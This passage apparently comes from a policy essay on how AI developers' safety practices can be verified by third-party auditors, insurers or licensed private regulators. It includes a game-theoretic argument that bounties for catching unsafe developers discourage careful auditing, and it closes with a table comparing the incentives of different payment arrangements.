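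Weil objects that supervising verifiers takes the same expertise that supporters of this model say governments lack. Hadfield and Clark accept part of this objection, saying that governments would need technical expertise and ample funding to oversee the market.

Hadfield and Clark defend private regulators by arguing that a government can watch five or ten of them more easily than a thousand companies, and that the regulators would have a reason to expose rivals that cheated. This argument is good for AI in hiring or banking, where there are many companies to supervise, but weak for frontier AI, which has so few developers that a government might have as many regulators to watch as developers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition between regulators is hard to sustain if only two or three companies make a particular kind of AI.

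Checking a verifier can still take less expertise than replacing it. A small public team could repeat a few audits in depth, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, even if it couldn't carry out all of them. Weil's proposal would also require some government expertise. He says a government would need only to set the minimum insurance cover and check that insurers were solvent, but he also leaves the government to oversee the extreme risks, which are the hardest to assess.

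Scholl doubts that the threat of losing a licence would be enough to keep verifiers strict. Credit rating agencies had government approval too, but their penalties came about a decade late and never threatened their survival. An agency that had refused to inflate its ratings would have lost business immediately. He expects verifiers to do the minimum the government requires, as quickly and cheaply as possible. Some customers might prefer a developer with a lenient verifier, because they don't bear the full risk.

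Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from choosing lenient ones. But Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. That would happen only if verifiers had nothing to compete for besides developers' business. The Gujarat reform combined random assignment with a bonus for accuracy, and a government or fund could give more work to verifiers whose findings held up when rechecked.

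Freedman also hopes that verification can keep technical facts separate from politics. Scholl answers that vaccines came under political attack despite the evidence that they are safe.

These criticisms have most force if verification is meant to be a complete solution. Developers already choose their own evaluators, who usually have no licence to lose, so even a weak licensing system might improve on current practice. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Freedman and Hadfield expect trusted verification to make AI insurance possible, and Weil says that adding insurance to the FRONTIER Act would take only an amendment.

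### Why a bounty for catching unsafe developers fails

A government that pays auditors has to decide what to pay them for. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) found that paying them only when they catch a developer being unsafe undermines the careful auditing it is meant to encourage, even though a careless auditor would earn nothing.

In their model, AI companies race to bring a new technology to market, and skipping safety work makes them faster. An auditor can invest in good methods or do almost nothing. The companies see the auditor's choice before deciding how careful to be. The government can't tell good auditors from bad ones in advance.

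The published version, *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), gives an example in which an auditor that invests in good methods spends 1 more than it earns in fees, and the bounty for catching unsafe behaviour is 1.2. If the auditor invests, the companies behave safely, so it catches nobody and loses 1. If it doesn't invest, the companies behave unsafely, but it fails to catch them and breaks even. Auditors therefore stop investing. A larger bounty doesn't help, because an auditor that deters all unsafe behaviour never collects it.

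Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor and taking the money back from any that misses unsafe behaviour it should have caught. They call these payments "Vigilant Incentives". With a payment of 1.2, a good auditor earns 0.2, while a bad one loses the payment and earns 0. Like Weil's insurance, the payment works because the auditor loses money when it misses something.

The government therefore has to discover what auditors miss. The calculation above assumes that it always does. If it finds only half the misses, a bad auditor keeps 0.6 on average, and the payment has to exceed 2 for a good auditor to do better. If it finds one in ten, the payment has to exceed 10.

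The model doesn't predict perfect safety even when the government sees everything, because auditors and companies copy whoever is doing well, so auditors sometimes grow complacent and unsafe behaviour returns. A government that audited companies directly, with equally good methods, would deter more unsafe behaviour. But it would slow companies down when the risks were low enough that society would gain from speed. Private auditors tend to stop investing in those cases, which Bova and colleagues count as an advantage. They add that overregulation matters less when AI does a lot of harm to outsiders.

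Some of the model's assumptions fit frontier AI poorly. The main results come from a market with 50 AI companies, and the benefits of paying auditors were weaker with ten. The model also matches companies with auditors instead of letting companies shop for a lenient auditor.

Its warning about bounties applies beyond government payments. If donors or journalists credited only evaluators that exposed a scandal, an evaluator that made developers more careful would seem to have achieved nothing. Bounties can also tempt auditors to exaggerate or invent faults.

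### The options in Example A

The table shows the effort that each arrangement produces when buyers bear 20 of the 100 and the auditor is honest. The last column uses the unreliable test instead of the perfect audit. The licence figures use the earlier example, in which a product that fails can't be sold.

| Who pays | Who selects the auditor | Who loses if the report is wrong, apart from the victims | Effort, perfect audit | Effort, unreliable audit |
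|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | The auditor, if readers find out | 0.1 | 0 |
| Developer, with back-checks and fines | Developer or a supervisory body | The auditor, if a back-check finds the error | 0.1 | 0 |
| Developer, in a regulatory market where it needs a pass to sell | Developer, from a licensed list | The auditor, if the government revokes its licence | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Insurer, covering 60 | Insurer | The insurer, up to the limit of the policy | 0.4 | 0.06 |
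| Industry levy | The fund | The auditor, if the fund stops giving it work | 0.1 | 0 |
| Government, publishing reports only | Government | The auditor, if the government takes back its payment | 0.1 | 0 |
| Government, with a licence to sell | Government | The auditor, if the government takes back its payment | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Donors | The evaluator, with the developer's consent | The evaluator, if donors find out | 0.1 | 0 |
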